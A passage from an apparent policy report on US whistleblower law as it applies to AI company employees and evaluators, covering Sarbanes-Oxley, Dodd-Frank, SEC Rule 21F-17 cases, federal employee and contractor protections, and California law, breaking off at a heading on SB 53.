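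In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also feared that the company would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting evaluators' access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, so METR kept its role. The accompanying protocols cover discussions with employees, disputes and publication. Employees who deal with these evaluators can now cite a written procedure if someone later questions what they said.

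The fear about access was better founded. On 12 September Altman had publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Transluce says its access is not comparable, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought OpenAI appeared to be retreating from the pledge. None of the three attributes the limits to the dismissals, and a company might well start with a restricted pilot anyway. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

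## Whistleblower law in finance

Two federal laws protect people who report that a company is deceiving its investors. Sayidali and colleagues point out that Congress passed the first, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the fraud at the energy company Enron, and the second, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis. Both cover staff at some AI companies, but only for certain kinds of report.

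### Sarbanes-Oxley

The whistleblower section of Sarbanes-Oxley applies to companies whose shares trade on an American exchange, and to others that must file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Since 2010 it has expressly covered subsidiaries whose results appear in a listed parent's accounts, which helps staff at Google DeepMind. According to Gitau and colleagues, Congress added subsidiaries because the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many on the grounds that the worker's direct employer was a private subsidiary.

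The act also protects employees of a listed company's contractors. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), two employees of private firms that ran the Fidelity mutual funds said their employers had punished them for reporting suspected fraud. The funds were public companies with no employees of their own, so a law limited to direct employees would have protected nobody who managed them. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the workers. The dissenters objected that even a babysitter working for a listed company's employee could now bring a claim. The majority left the outer limits of the act's protection to later cases.

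OpenAI supplies models to Microsoft, a listed company, so an OpenAI employee could try to rely on *Lawson*. The argument looks weak if the warning is about OpenAI's own conduct, since the Fidelity workers were reporting fraud that affected the public funds' shareholders. Gitau and colleagues see a closer parallel with outside evaluators, who learn a developer's secrets without being its employees. But evaluators often work under unpaid partnerships, and it is unclear whether these would make them contractors.

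A report qualifies if the employee reasonably believes it concerns mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of any SEC rule, or a breach of federal law on fraud against shareholders. The employee can give it to a supervisor, to someone else at the company with authority to investigate, to a federal agency or to a member of Congress. Journalists are not on the list, and in *Tides v. Boeing* (2011) the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of two Boeing auditors who had talked to a Seattle newspaper about weaknesses in the company's financial controls.

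An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. Its workplace safety agency, OSHA, investigates and can order the company to take the employee back while the case continues. Either side can then ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, appeal to the department's review board and finally go to a federal appeals court. If the department has not reached a final decision within 180 days, the employee can start again in a federal trial court and ask for a jury. A company cannot use an arbitration clause signed in advance to keep the case out of court.

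An employee who wins gets their job back, with lost pay, interest, legal fees and compensation for other harm, but no punitive damages. A separate part of the act makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to retaliate against someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about any federal offence. This part also applies to private companies, but prosecutors have rarely used it.

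### The contributing-factor test

Sarbanes-Oxley makes retaliation easier to prove than most employment laws do. The employee has to show four things, each of them more likely than not:

1. The employee made a report that the act protects.
2. The company knew or suspected it.
3. The company then took some harmful action, such as dismissal or demotion.
4. The report was a contributing factor in that action, meaning that it played some part.

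If the employee succeeds, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing without the report. This is a higher standard than the employee faced.

Suppose a tester at a listed AI company tells her manager that a quarterly filing misstates the results of a hacking test. A month later the company discovers that she emailed test results to her personal account, and it dismisses her. She can accept that the email was one reason for her dismissal and argue, perhaps by pointing to the timing, that her warning was another. She does not have to show that the email was a pretext. The company then has to show that it would have dismissed her for the email alone, and it may lose if it has no record of dismissing colleagues who did the same.

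In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an employee must show that whistleblowing contributed to the employer's decision, but does not have to prove retaliatory intent. Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for UBS, and SEC rules required him to certify that his reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant them. UBS dismissed him soon afterwards, despite a strong performance review. A jury awarded him about $900,000, but the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, threw out the verdict because the judge had not told jurors to look for retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling.

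After the ruling, the Second Circuit threw out the verdict in Murray's case again in February 2025, by two votes to one. The trial judge had defined a contributing factor as one that "tended to affect" the decision, but the majority thought the report had to have actually affected it.

Murray's complaint was about his own work, and a safety tester's complaint usually is too. An employer might argue that complaints made as part of the job deserve no protection. The Labor Department's review board rejected that argument in *Robinson v. Morgan Stanley* (2010), which concerned an internal auditor. Courts don't have to follow the board, but the act's text has no exception for people whose job is to find problems.

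### Dodd-Frank

Under Dodd-Frank, a person whose tip leads to an SEC case with sanctions above $1 million can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected, as Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC's Latest Enforcement Sweep* explains. The information must be original and given voluntarily. Someone with a lawyer can apply anonymously. If the SEC collected $18 million in sanctions, the award would be between $1.8 million and $5.4 million.

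Few people who report to the SEC receive a whistleblower award. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reports that the SEC received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals in fiscal 2025 and paid about $60 million to 48 whistleblowers, or about $1.25 million each on average. Whistleblowers who go to the press first can lose out on an award. Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award* describes a man who received nothing after telling a journalist about a possible foreign bribery scheme and giving the SEC the same information only when its investigation was well under way.

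Dodd-Frank also forbids retaliation by both private and listed employers. An OpenAI employee who tells the SEC that the company is misleading its investors is protected, even though OpenAI has no listed shares. The employee can sue directly in federal court, usually within six years, and recover twice the lost pay. These terms are better than those in Sarbanes-Oxley, but Dodd-Frank lacks that law's contributing-factor test, and appeals courts have let employers send Dodd-Frank claims to arbitration.

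An Anthropic engineer on the median pay reported earlier makes about $557,000 a year, of which $240,000 to $312,000 is cash. Two years without work would cost the engineer roughly $480,000 to $624,000 in cash. Sarbanes-Oxley would restore that amount and Dodd-Frank would double it, to between $960,000 and $1.25 million, less any adjustment for what the engineer earned elsewhere.

The main risk for whistleblowers under Dodd-Frank is reporting to their employer before they report to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, told senior managers about suspected securities violations, and the company dismissed him. He had not told the SEC, and he had missed the 180-day deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Dodd-Frank did not protect him, because it defines a whistleblower as someone who has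 given information to the SEC.

Most employees raise a problem with their manager first, and the ruling puts them at a disadvantage for doing so. At a listed company, an employee who reports to the SEC and then tells a manager can use both laws, even if the company retaliates only for the internal warning. At a private company, the internal warning may not be protected under either law, so the employee would probably have to show that the company retaliated for the report to the SEC.

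### Rule 21F-17

Retaliation law helps people who have already spoken up, while the SEC's anti-impediment rule, Rule 21F-17, applies to contracts that might stop them from speaking up at all. Under the rule, in force since August 2011 and quoted in the SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), nobody may "take any action to impede an individual" from contacting SEC staff directly about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

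The SEC brought its first case over a contract's wording in April 2015, against the engineering firm KBR. According to the SEC order, KBR required witnesses in its internal investigations to sign a statement promising not to discuss their interviews "without the prior authorization of the Law Department" and warning that they could lose their jobs if they did. The SEC (2015) found no apparent case in which KBR had stopped anyone from reporting, but fined it because the wording could have discouraged them.

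The rule does not require proof that a contract silenced anyone, for a practical reason. People silenced by a contract are unlikely to tell the SEC about it, so if such proof were required, the SEC would seldom catch the contracts that silence people most effectively. Freshfields' *The Foot Locker Signal in a Fragmenting Whistleblower System* (2026) calls the rule "prophylactic in the purest sense".

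A company can also break the rule by removing the reward for reporting. Monolith Resources, an energy company, made some departing employees give up any whistleblower award. Monolith was privately held, and the SEC (2023) stressed that the rule applies to private companies too.

| Company | What the document did | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| KBR, 2015 | Required the legal department's permission to discuss an internal investigation | $130,000 |
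| Monolith Resources, 2023 | Made departing staff waive awards | $225,000 |
| J.P. Morgan Securities, 2024 | Let clients answer the SEC's questions but not approach it themselves | $18 million |
| Foot Locker, 2026 | Made departing staff waive awards in return for severance | $148,000 |

J.P. Morgan's penalty appears to be the largest for breaking this rule alone. According to the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024), the firm asked hundreds of clients to sign such terms when it paid them a credit or settlement of more than $1,000.

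The latest known case is the SEC's penalty against Foot Locker, announced on 22 May 2026. Debevoise & Plimpton's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) calculates that it came to $1,000 for each of 148 separation agreements. The agreements expressly allowed staff to take complaints to the SEC, and the retailer had begun removing the waiver before the SEC contacted it, but some of its templates kept the waiver until June 2024. Regulatory Oversight notes that this was the first such action under the SEC's current chair, Paul Atkins. The penalty was well below many earlier ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026).

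Penalties of this size hardly matter to a large AI company. Whistleblower awards require sanctions above $1 million, and three of the four penalties in the table are too small to qualify, so employees have little financial reason to report a clause that breaks the rule unless they know of a larger violation. The rule also gives them no right to sue over the clause. Its main effect is probably that lawyers now routinely add an exception for government agencies to confidentiality agreements.

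### The 2024 complaint about OpenAI

In June 2024, weeks after OpenAI withdrew its exit terms, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC about the company's agreements. Their lawyer then wrote to Gary Gensler, the SEC's chair at the time, on 1 July, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The letter became public on 13 July, after The Washington Post obtained it from Senator Chuck Grassley's office.

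According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024), the whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements barred staff from telling the SEC about securities violations, made them waive any whistleblower award, and required them to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* adds that the non-disparagement clauses contained no exception for the SEC. If these descriptions are accurate, the agreements had the same faults as KBR's and Monolith's, and OpenAI could not have defended itself by pointing out that it was private or that the agreements had silenced nobody.

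The whistleblowers asked the SEC's commissioners to approve an investigation immediately and to review OpenAI's efforts to fix its agreements, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). They also asked the SEC to make OpenAI hand over every agreement with a confidentiality clause, tell past and present staff of their right to report, and pay a fine for each improper agreement. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make protected disclosures, and pointed to the changes in its exit papers.

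On 1 August, Grassley (2024) wrote to Sam Altman with concerns that the agreements might be stifling disclosures to regulators. The whistleblowers' law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, made the broader claim in *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) that the contracts blocked staff from raising AI safety concerns with federal regulators. The contracts may well have done so, but Rule 21F-17 protects only communications with the SEC about possible securities violations. A clause that allowed those communications but barred staff from reporting a dangerous model to another agency would not breach the rule.

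The complaint has had no known outcome. The Washington Post reported in *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the newspaper could not determine whether an investigation had begun. No penalty against OpenAI has been announced since. The Foot Locker order was the first under Atkins, so there was none against OpenAI in his first year in office. The SEC often closes investigations without telling the public, so it may have looked into the agreements and decided that OpenAI's changes were enough, or it may never have opened a case.

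### When an AI danger is a securities violation

A researcher who tells the SEC only that a model could help someone build a weapon has not reported a securities violation. Financial whistleblower laws cover the report if the company has told investors something different. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), by two whistleblower lawyers, describes the same limit on Sarbanes-Oxley.

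The false statement has to be fairly specific. If a company writes in a share prospectus that it tests every model for hacking ability before release, and an employee knows that it skipped the test for one model, the employee has a reasonable case. If the company writes only that it takes safety seriously, a court would probably find this too vague for any investor to rely on. The statement also has to concern something that matters to investors. A small lapse in testing might not qualify, but a danger that could lead to a ban or huge lawsuits probably would. An employee who reasonably but mistakenly believes that a statement meets both requirements is still protected.

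Whistleblowers have raised product safety concerns through SEC complaints before. In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, filed at least eight, arguing that the company's public statements about harm to its users contradicted its own research. The SEC has not announced a case based on her complaints.

A company can also break SEC rules without lying. Listed companies must have procedures that bring important information to the people who write their filings. In 2023 the games company Activision Blizzard paid $35 million to settle charges that it lacked such procedures for complaints of workplace misconduct, and that its separation agreements broke Rule 21F-17. An employee of an AI company could similarly report that safety results never reach the people who describe the company's risks to investors. This may be easier to prove than fraud, since the employee needn't show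 that anyone intended to deceive.

Sarbanes-Oxley may also protect employees who report wire fraud against customers. In *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011), which concerned staff who had reported falsified drug-trial data, the Labor Department's review board held that a report of mail or wire fraud need not involve shareholders. On that reading, the act could protect someone who reports that a listed AI company uses invented test results to sell a model to hospitals. Some courts have read the act more narrowly.

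Even a protected report may achieve little. The SEC (2026) brought 348 enforcement actions in the fiscal year that ended in September, far fewer than the number of tips it receives, and its staff are mostly lawyers and accountants. The SEC can penalise a company for misleading investors but cannot order it to withdraw a dangerous model. An honest warning in a prospectus that a model may cause mass casualties would satisfy securities law without making the model any safer.

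### Anthropic's listing and OpenAI's delay

Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed to sell shares to the public. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, after a record $81.3 billion share sale, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX, which owns xAI, had gone public in June.

OpenAI is still private, and the confidential filing it announced in June does not make it a reporting company. Altman told Fortune in September that OpenAI would not rush to list (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). By 1 December it expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

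The listing gives Anthropic's staff Sarbanes-Oxley protection. An employee who tells a manager that the company is misleading shareholders about its safety testing can now use the contributing-factor test, take a retaliation claim to the Labor Department and refuse to arbitrate it. An OpenAI employee who gives a manager the same warning about OpenAI's investors has none of these protections, and would have to take the much bigger step of writing to the SEC.

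Anthropic also has to tell investors far more than before, first in its prospectus and then in regular reports that its chief executive and finance chief must certify. An employee may know that a statement in these documents about testing, security or the risks of its models is false. OpenAI also makes statements to investors, since it is trying to raise up to $20 billion, but it makes them privately, so a safety researcher may never see them.

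A listing also gives a company new reasons to keep staff quiet. An unpublished test result that would delay a major model could move the share price, and an employee who trades on it, or passes it to someone who does, may be guilty of insider trading. Companies usually respond by tightening the rules on who may see such information and discuss it outside the company. Those rules can't bar employees from reporting to the SEC, but they can make talking to an outside evaluator riskier than before the listing.

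## Whistleblower law for government staff and contractors

Finance law generally protects a warning about a dangerous AI model only if the company has misled investors about it. The law for US government staff also protects warnings about the danger itself, even if no one has broken a rule. Employees of AI companies can't use that law directly. But Congress copied its test for danger into the laws for government contractors, and several leading AI companies have had federal contracts.

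### The Whistleblower Protection Act

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers employees, former employees and job applicants at most executive agencies. That should include the people who test AI models at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024), the Act excludes contractors' employees, officials in policy-making posts, and staff of the FBI, the CIA, the National Security Agency and other intelligence agencies.

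The Act protects reports of:

- a violation of any law, rule or regulation
- gross mismanagement
- grossly wasteful spending
- misuse of official power
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety

Amendments in 2012 extended protection, on similar conditions, to people who report that officials are suppressing or distorting research. This could help a government scientist who reports that her findings about an AI model were blocked from publication.

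The employee needs only a reasonable belief, but a mere disagreement over policy doesn't qualify. The employee's motive doesn't matter here, though it does under the trade secret immunity.

The Office of Special Counsel (OSC), an independent agency, investigates complaints of retaliation. Employees can also take their cases to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), a tribunal for federal staff. The MSPB applies the contributing-factor test, which an employee can meet by showing that the official knew of the report and acted soon afterwards. Congress later based the Sarbanes-Oxley test on this one.

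### "Substantial and specific danger"

The danger test dates from the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, and the leading case on it concerns police patrols. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, told *The Washington Post* that her force had too little money and too few officers to keep the public safe. The Interior Department dismissed her. The MSPB at first treated her remarks as one side of a policy dispute, but the appeals court that hears most federal employment cases told it to consider the danger separately. The Federal Circuit's *Chambers v. DOI* (2010) lists three main factors:

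1. how likely the harm is
2. how soon it may happen
3. how serious it would be

The likelihood and timing of a harm help determine whether a danger is specific, and the seriousness of the harm helps determine whether the danger is substantial. Chambers had told a reporter that accidents had increased on a parkway where two officers often patrolled instead of the recommended four. The court held that the Act protected this statement because the harm was serious, had already happened and had a stated cause. The Act did not protect her statement to the same reporter that she had asked for $8 million more for the next year. The MSPB ordered her reinstatement in January 2011, seven years after the department suspended her.

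Whistleblower law can protect employees who report a danger before anyone is hurt. The Federal Circuit cited the case of a body armour designer who warned that soldiers faced stronger mines than those he had been told to design for. It also cited the case of an employee at an agency that moved nuclear weapons, who objected to a plan to put people without safety training in charge of safety. Her detailed account of the risks was enough to get her case heard.

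A government tester might report that a model due for release next week gave working instructions for attacking hospital networks, and that its safeguards failed in eight of ten attempts. That harm is serious, fairly likely and would occur soon. A warning that a later model might escape human control within ten years would probably fail the test, however grave the harm, because the court excluded dangers that depend on "speculative or improbable conditions" and gave less weight to distant ones.

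The tester may face another obstacle because the danger comes from a private company. In *Covington v. Department of the Interior* (2023), the MSPB held that a report of wrongdoing by an outside body can be protected only if the wrongdoing involves the government's interests or reputation. A tester would have a stronger claim if a federal agency used the model or had approved it.

### MacLean and disclosure to the press

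Government employees can sometimes tell a journalist about a danger without losing their legal protection. In July 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) briefed its air marshals, the armed officers who guard passenger flights, on a plot to hijack aircraft. A few days later it texted one of them, Robert MacLean, that all overnight missions from Las Vegas were cancelled. His supervisor told him the agency wanted to save money on hotels, and an agent in the inspector general's office told him nothing could be done.

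MacLean told an MSNBC reporter. After the story appeared, members of Congress protested, and the TSA put the marshals back on the flights within 24 hours. The agency learned only later that he was the source and dismissed him in April 2006 for revealing sensitive security information.

The Act does not protect a public disclosure that is "specifically prohibited by law". A TSA regulation plainly prohibited MacLean's disclosure, so the Supreme Court had to decide whether a regulation counts as law. In *Dep't of Homeland Sec. v. MacLean* (2015), seven of the nine justices held that it does not. Congress had written "law, rule, or regulation" elsewhere in the same sentence but only "law" in the exception. The majority also reasoned that if regulations counted, an agency could escape the Act by writing a regulation against whistleblowing.

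The government had warned that the ruling would let each of the TSA's 60,000 employees decide what was safe to reveal. The Supreme Court called such concerns legitimate but left them to Congress and the president. Congress can override the protection by passing a statute that itself forbids a particular kind of disclosure, as can the president by ordering secrecy for national defence or foreign affairs.

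The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal companies' trade secrets without authorisation, and it would probably count as "law" here. A government AI tester could therefore tell a newspaper that a model is dangerous but might lose protection by explaining how the company trained it. An employee of the company would have no comparable protection for either statement.

### Confidentiality agreements in government

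Since 2012, a federal agency may not enforce a confidentiality agreement unless the agreement includes a set statement that it does not override existing whistleblower rights. The statement mentions communications to Congress, reports to an inspector general and "any other whistleblower protection". The Congressional Research Service notes that enforcing a confidentiality agreement counts as a personnel action, like a dismissal or a transfer. An employee can therefore challenge the enforcement as retaliation.

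Private employers face much weaker rules. A company that leaves out the trade secret notice can still enforce the agreement, and SEC Rule 21F-17 covers only contact with the SEC. An AI company could give its staff most of the benefit of the government rule by adding a similar sentence to every contract, without giving up any claim to its trade secrets.

Since 2015, Congress has also used its spending laws to bar agencies from giving contracts to companies whose confidentiality agreements stop staff from reporting waste, fraud or abuse to federal investigators. This restriction does not clearly cover reports of danger that involve no waste, fraud or abuse.

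### Classified information and intelligence staff

Federal employees who learn of a danger through classified work cannot take it to the press, but the Act protects them if they tell OSC, an inspector general or an official the agency has chosen to receive such reports. They can also tell Congress, unless an intelligence agency classified the information or it would reveal intelligence sources and methods.

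Intelligence agency employees have a separate procedure under a 1998 law. They take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. The process can stall if the complaint is about the agency head. *Congress Must Protect Whistleblowers After a Year of Attacks*, published by POGO, which campaigns for government accountability, describes an allegation that Tulsi Gabbard, as director of national intelligence, interfered with a complaint and blocked it for several months. She denied interfering.

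Intelligence staff who suffer retaliation can't go to the MSPB. An inspector general reviews their claims, and a panel of three inspectors general may hear an appeal but can only recommend a remedy to the agency. Even at ordinary agencies, the MSPB cannot review the loss of a security clearance. This is a serious gap for AI staff on classified projects, because they can't do the work without a clearance and their employer may have no other job to offer.

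### Reports made as part of the job

The Constitution gives government employees little protection for what they say or write as part of their jobs. Richard Ceballos, a prosecutor in Los Angeles, wrote a memo to his supervisors questioning the accuracy of a police statement used to get a search warrant. He said they punished him for it. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect the memo, because he had written it as part of his job.

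The Whistleblower Protection Act is more generous. It protects most employees who report a problem in the course of their work, but those whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing face a heavier burden of proof. They must prove that the official who acted against them meant to punish them for the report. Showing that the official knew about the report and acted soon afterward may not be enough. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) wants Congress to remove this extra burden.

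An agency's internal investigator clearly belongs to that group. A government scientist who tests AI models probably doesn't, because the job is to find dangerous capabilities, not misconduct. If the same rule applied at AI companies, lawyers would argue over whether checking a company's compliance with its own safety framework is more like testing or investigation.

### AI companies as federal contractors

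A law from 2013, now 41 U.S.C. 4712, forbids federal contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients from punishing employees for making certain reports. A similar law, 10 U.S.C. 4701, covers contractors of the Defense Department and NASA. Both laws protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety and use the contributing-factor test. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so these laws may protect employees of those companies.

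The laws are less clear about which dangers count. An employee who reports that a model supplied to the army misidentifies civilians has a strong case. The case is less certain if the danger is in a chatbot that the company sells only to the public. The 2013 law requires reports of mismanagement, abuse of authority and legal violations to relate to a federal contract or grant, but it doesn't set that condition for reports of danger. The defence version puts danger in a separate paragraph that doesn't mention contracts. Read literally, both laws could protect a warning about any product of a company that has a federal contract.

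A company would reply that Congress wrote these laws to protect public money and government work, and did not intend one small contract to expose a whole business to whistleblower claims. Courts do not appear to have settled the question for an AI company's commercial products. A whistleblower could reasonably argue for the literal reading in a lawsuit, but it is too uncertain to rely on when deciding whether to speak.

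Protection also depends on who receives the report. The laws protect reports to members of Congress and their committees, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office, law enforcement and officials who oversee the contract. They also protect reports to a manager or other employee whose job includes investigating misconduct. They don't cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators. A general memo to colleagues might not be protected either, so it helps to find out who at the company has the duty to investigate.

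Someone who suffers retaliation has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general. If the agency refuses relief or has not acted within 210 days, the employee can sue in federal court. But in *Robertson v. Intratek* (2020), a federal appeals court let a contractor send a claim under the 2013 law to arbitration because the law's text does not forbid it. A bill to strengthen the contractor laws had passed the Senate and a House committee, according to POGO.

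Coverage also depends on facts that an employee may not know. Agencies often buy software through resellers or cloud companies, and a court might have to decide whether this makes the developer a subcontractor. The 2013 law does not cover work for intelligence agencies, so an engineer on such a project would have to use the weaker intelligence procedure. Evaluators who examine a model for free have no clear claim against its developer, though Gitau and colleagues cite the 2013 law as a precedent for protecting people who inspect a company's work but are not its employees.

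### The False Claims Act

If an AI company lies to get federal money, the False Claims Act lets a private person, including an employee, sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what the company pays. The company can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. If the Justice Department takes over the case, the whistleblower normally receives 15 to 25 percent of the recovery.

Suppose a company sells an agency a model after falsely certifying that it passed required security tests, and the government loses $20 million. Triple damages come to $60 million, so the whistleblower would receive between $9 million and $15 million, which could make up for a lot of lost equity.

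In a similar real case, Brian Markus, a former cybersecurity director at the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne, accused the company of misrepresenting how well it met federal cybersecurity requirements. Aerojet paid $9 million to settle in 2022 without admitting liability.

The Act also forbids retaliation and offers reinstatement and double back pay. But the employee has to identify a false claim for payment, and the falsehood has to matter to the government's decision to pay. An employee therefore has no basis for a suit over a dangerous model that does everything the contract promised. Some courts have also expected compliance staff to make clear that they were warning of fraud and not just doing their normal work. The prospect of a suit does not excuse bulk copying of documents, as the court ruled in Mary Cafasso's case.

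### Nuclear power and aviation

Congress has also passed whistleblower laws for particular private industries, and the Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* (2024) collects them. The laws for nuclear power and aviation are useful models for AI because both industries rely on technical staff to report faults before an accident.

Courts also disagreed over duty speech in the nuclear industry. In *Mackowiak v. University Nuclear Systems* (1984), the Ninth Circuit held that the law protected a quality control inspector who had raised safety problems inside his company. Another appeals court ruled the same year that an inspector's internal report was not protected. Congress settled this in 1992 by expressly protecting reports to employers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also has an anti-impediment rule, which forbids employment agreements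 that discourage staff from raising matters within the commission's responsibilities. It can penalise a plant operator that breaks the rule.

The main aviation whistleblower law dates from 2000 and at first covered airlines and their contractors. Congress extended it to aircraft manufacturers in 2020, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people. It protects workers who report suspected violations of federal air safety rules to their employer or the government. Pilots and others can also send confidential reports of mistakes and hazards to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. NASA does not regulate airlines, so people have less reason to fear that a report will lead to punishment.

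These laws would be hard to copy for AI without also creating similar regulators. An aircraft engineer can usually name the safety standard that a part fails to meet, and the Federal Aviation Administration can ground the aircraft. Federal law has no comparable standards for AI models. This is the main argument for instead using the danger test in the whistleblower law for government employees, as the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would.

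### How well the protections work

The procedures for government staff are slow and complicated, and one federal court called them a "procedural obstacle course". The Office of Special Counsel's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* and the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026) give recent figures.

| What employees brought | Outcome in fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|
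| Complaints to OSC of retaliation and other banned personnel practices | 6,210 closed; 295 cases with a favourable result, 219 of them about whistleblowing |
| Disclosures of wrongdoing to OSC | 2,535 received; 23 referred to agency heads for investigation |
| Appeals to the MSPB, mostly from whistleblowers who had first gone to OSC | 512 decided: 330 dismissed, 88 settled, 94 decided on the merits |

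About one in twenty of the closed complaints brought a favourable result. Many complaints had nothing to do with whistleblowing, and others were weak or outside OSC's powers, so this does not mean that 95 percent of whistleblowers with good cases lost. A successful complaint can bring a large settlement. One chief financial officer, who lost a security clearance and then a job after reporting problems, settled for $600,000.

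The low number of referrals is more worrying, since OSC ordered an agency to investigate in response to fewer than one disclosure in a hundred. The year before, it had made 28 referrals from 1,757 disclosures, so referrals fell as disclosures rose. With about 123 staff and a record 9,820 new cases of all kinds, OSC may have had too little time to examine the disclosures closely.

Both bodies also lost leaders in February 2025, when President Trump dismissed Hampton Dellinger, the head of OSC, and Cathy Harris, the only Democrat on the MSPB. Members of Trump's cabinet then ran OSC on an acting basis. For about six months, until James Woodruff joined in October 2025, the MSPB had too few members to decide appeals. It had also been unable to decide them from January 2017 to March 2022, though its administrative judges kept hearing cases.

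In August 2026 the Senate confirmed new leaders for several agencies that the administration had cut or weakened (Newhouse, 2026, *Key oversight and federal workforce nominees confirmed by Senate*). By October, the Office of Special Counsel (OSC) had a Special Counsel again, Charles Baldis (OSC, *Press Releases*). This gives the office more stable leadership, but it is still unclear whether OSC will act independently of the president.

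A rule from February 2026 could remove many employees from the system by creating a category called Schedule Policy/Career for staff who influence policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* notes that the statutory protections exclude policy-making positions. The government's personnel office, OPM (2026), says that the ban on retaliation will still apply to these employees, but that their own agencies will enforce it instead of OSC. POGO expects the change to affect tens or hundreds of thousands of people, and opponents are challenging it in court.

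AI company staff are less exposed to these changes, because their complaints under the contractor laws don't go to OSC or the MSPB. But they must first complain to an inspector general, and Trump dismissed at least 17 inspectors general in January 2025. A court later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reverse them. A contractor's employee can still go to court after 210 days without a decision, but may have much less evidence if there was no thorough investigation.

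## California and New York law

Federal law helps AI company staff mainly when their employer has misled investors or works for the government. State employment law also applies to ordinary private companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered in California, so many of the people who build large AI models depend on its Labor Code.

### California's general law

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces, protects employees in every industry who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. They must report it to a government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct it. The section also protects employees who give evidence to a public body's investigation, but it does not cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators.

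California Labor Code section 1102.5 applies whether or not reporting is part of the employee's job, so a company can't defend itself by arguing that a safety tester was only doing her work. The law also protects reports of violations the employer already knew about. The California Supreme Court held this in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), which concerned a bartender who complained about unpaid wages.

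A harder problem for AI staff is that the section does not apply to an employer's actions against employees who violate the confidentiality of "trade secret information". A company could say that it dismissed someone for revealing a trade secret in a report, whatever the report was about. The federal immunity for confidential reports may not help, because it prevents liability under trade secret law but does not address dismissal.

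California employees benefit from the same contributing-factor test that applies under Sarbanes-Oxley. Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2022) notes that the California Supreme Court's decision in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022) settled which rules of proof apply.

Under SB 497, in force since January 2024, courts presume retaliation when an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of the report. The presumption is in a different section of the code, 98.6, but LCW explains that it covers whistleblowing under section 1102.5. If a tester reports a violation on 1 March and the company dismisses her on 15 May, 75 days later, the court presumes retaliation and the company has to produce evidence of another reason. The presumption would help the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the end of September 2026 only if they had reported a suspected violation of law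 in the previous 90 days. That period would have begun around the start of July, before the company disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

### What SB 53 added

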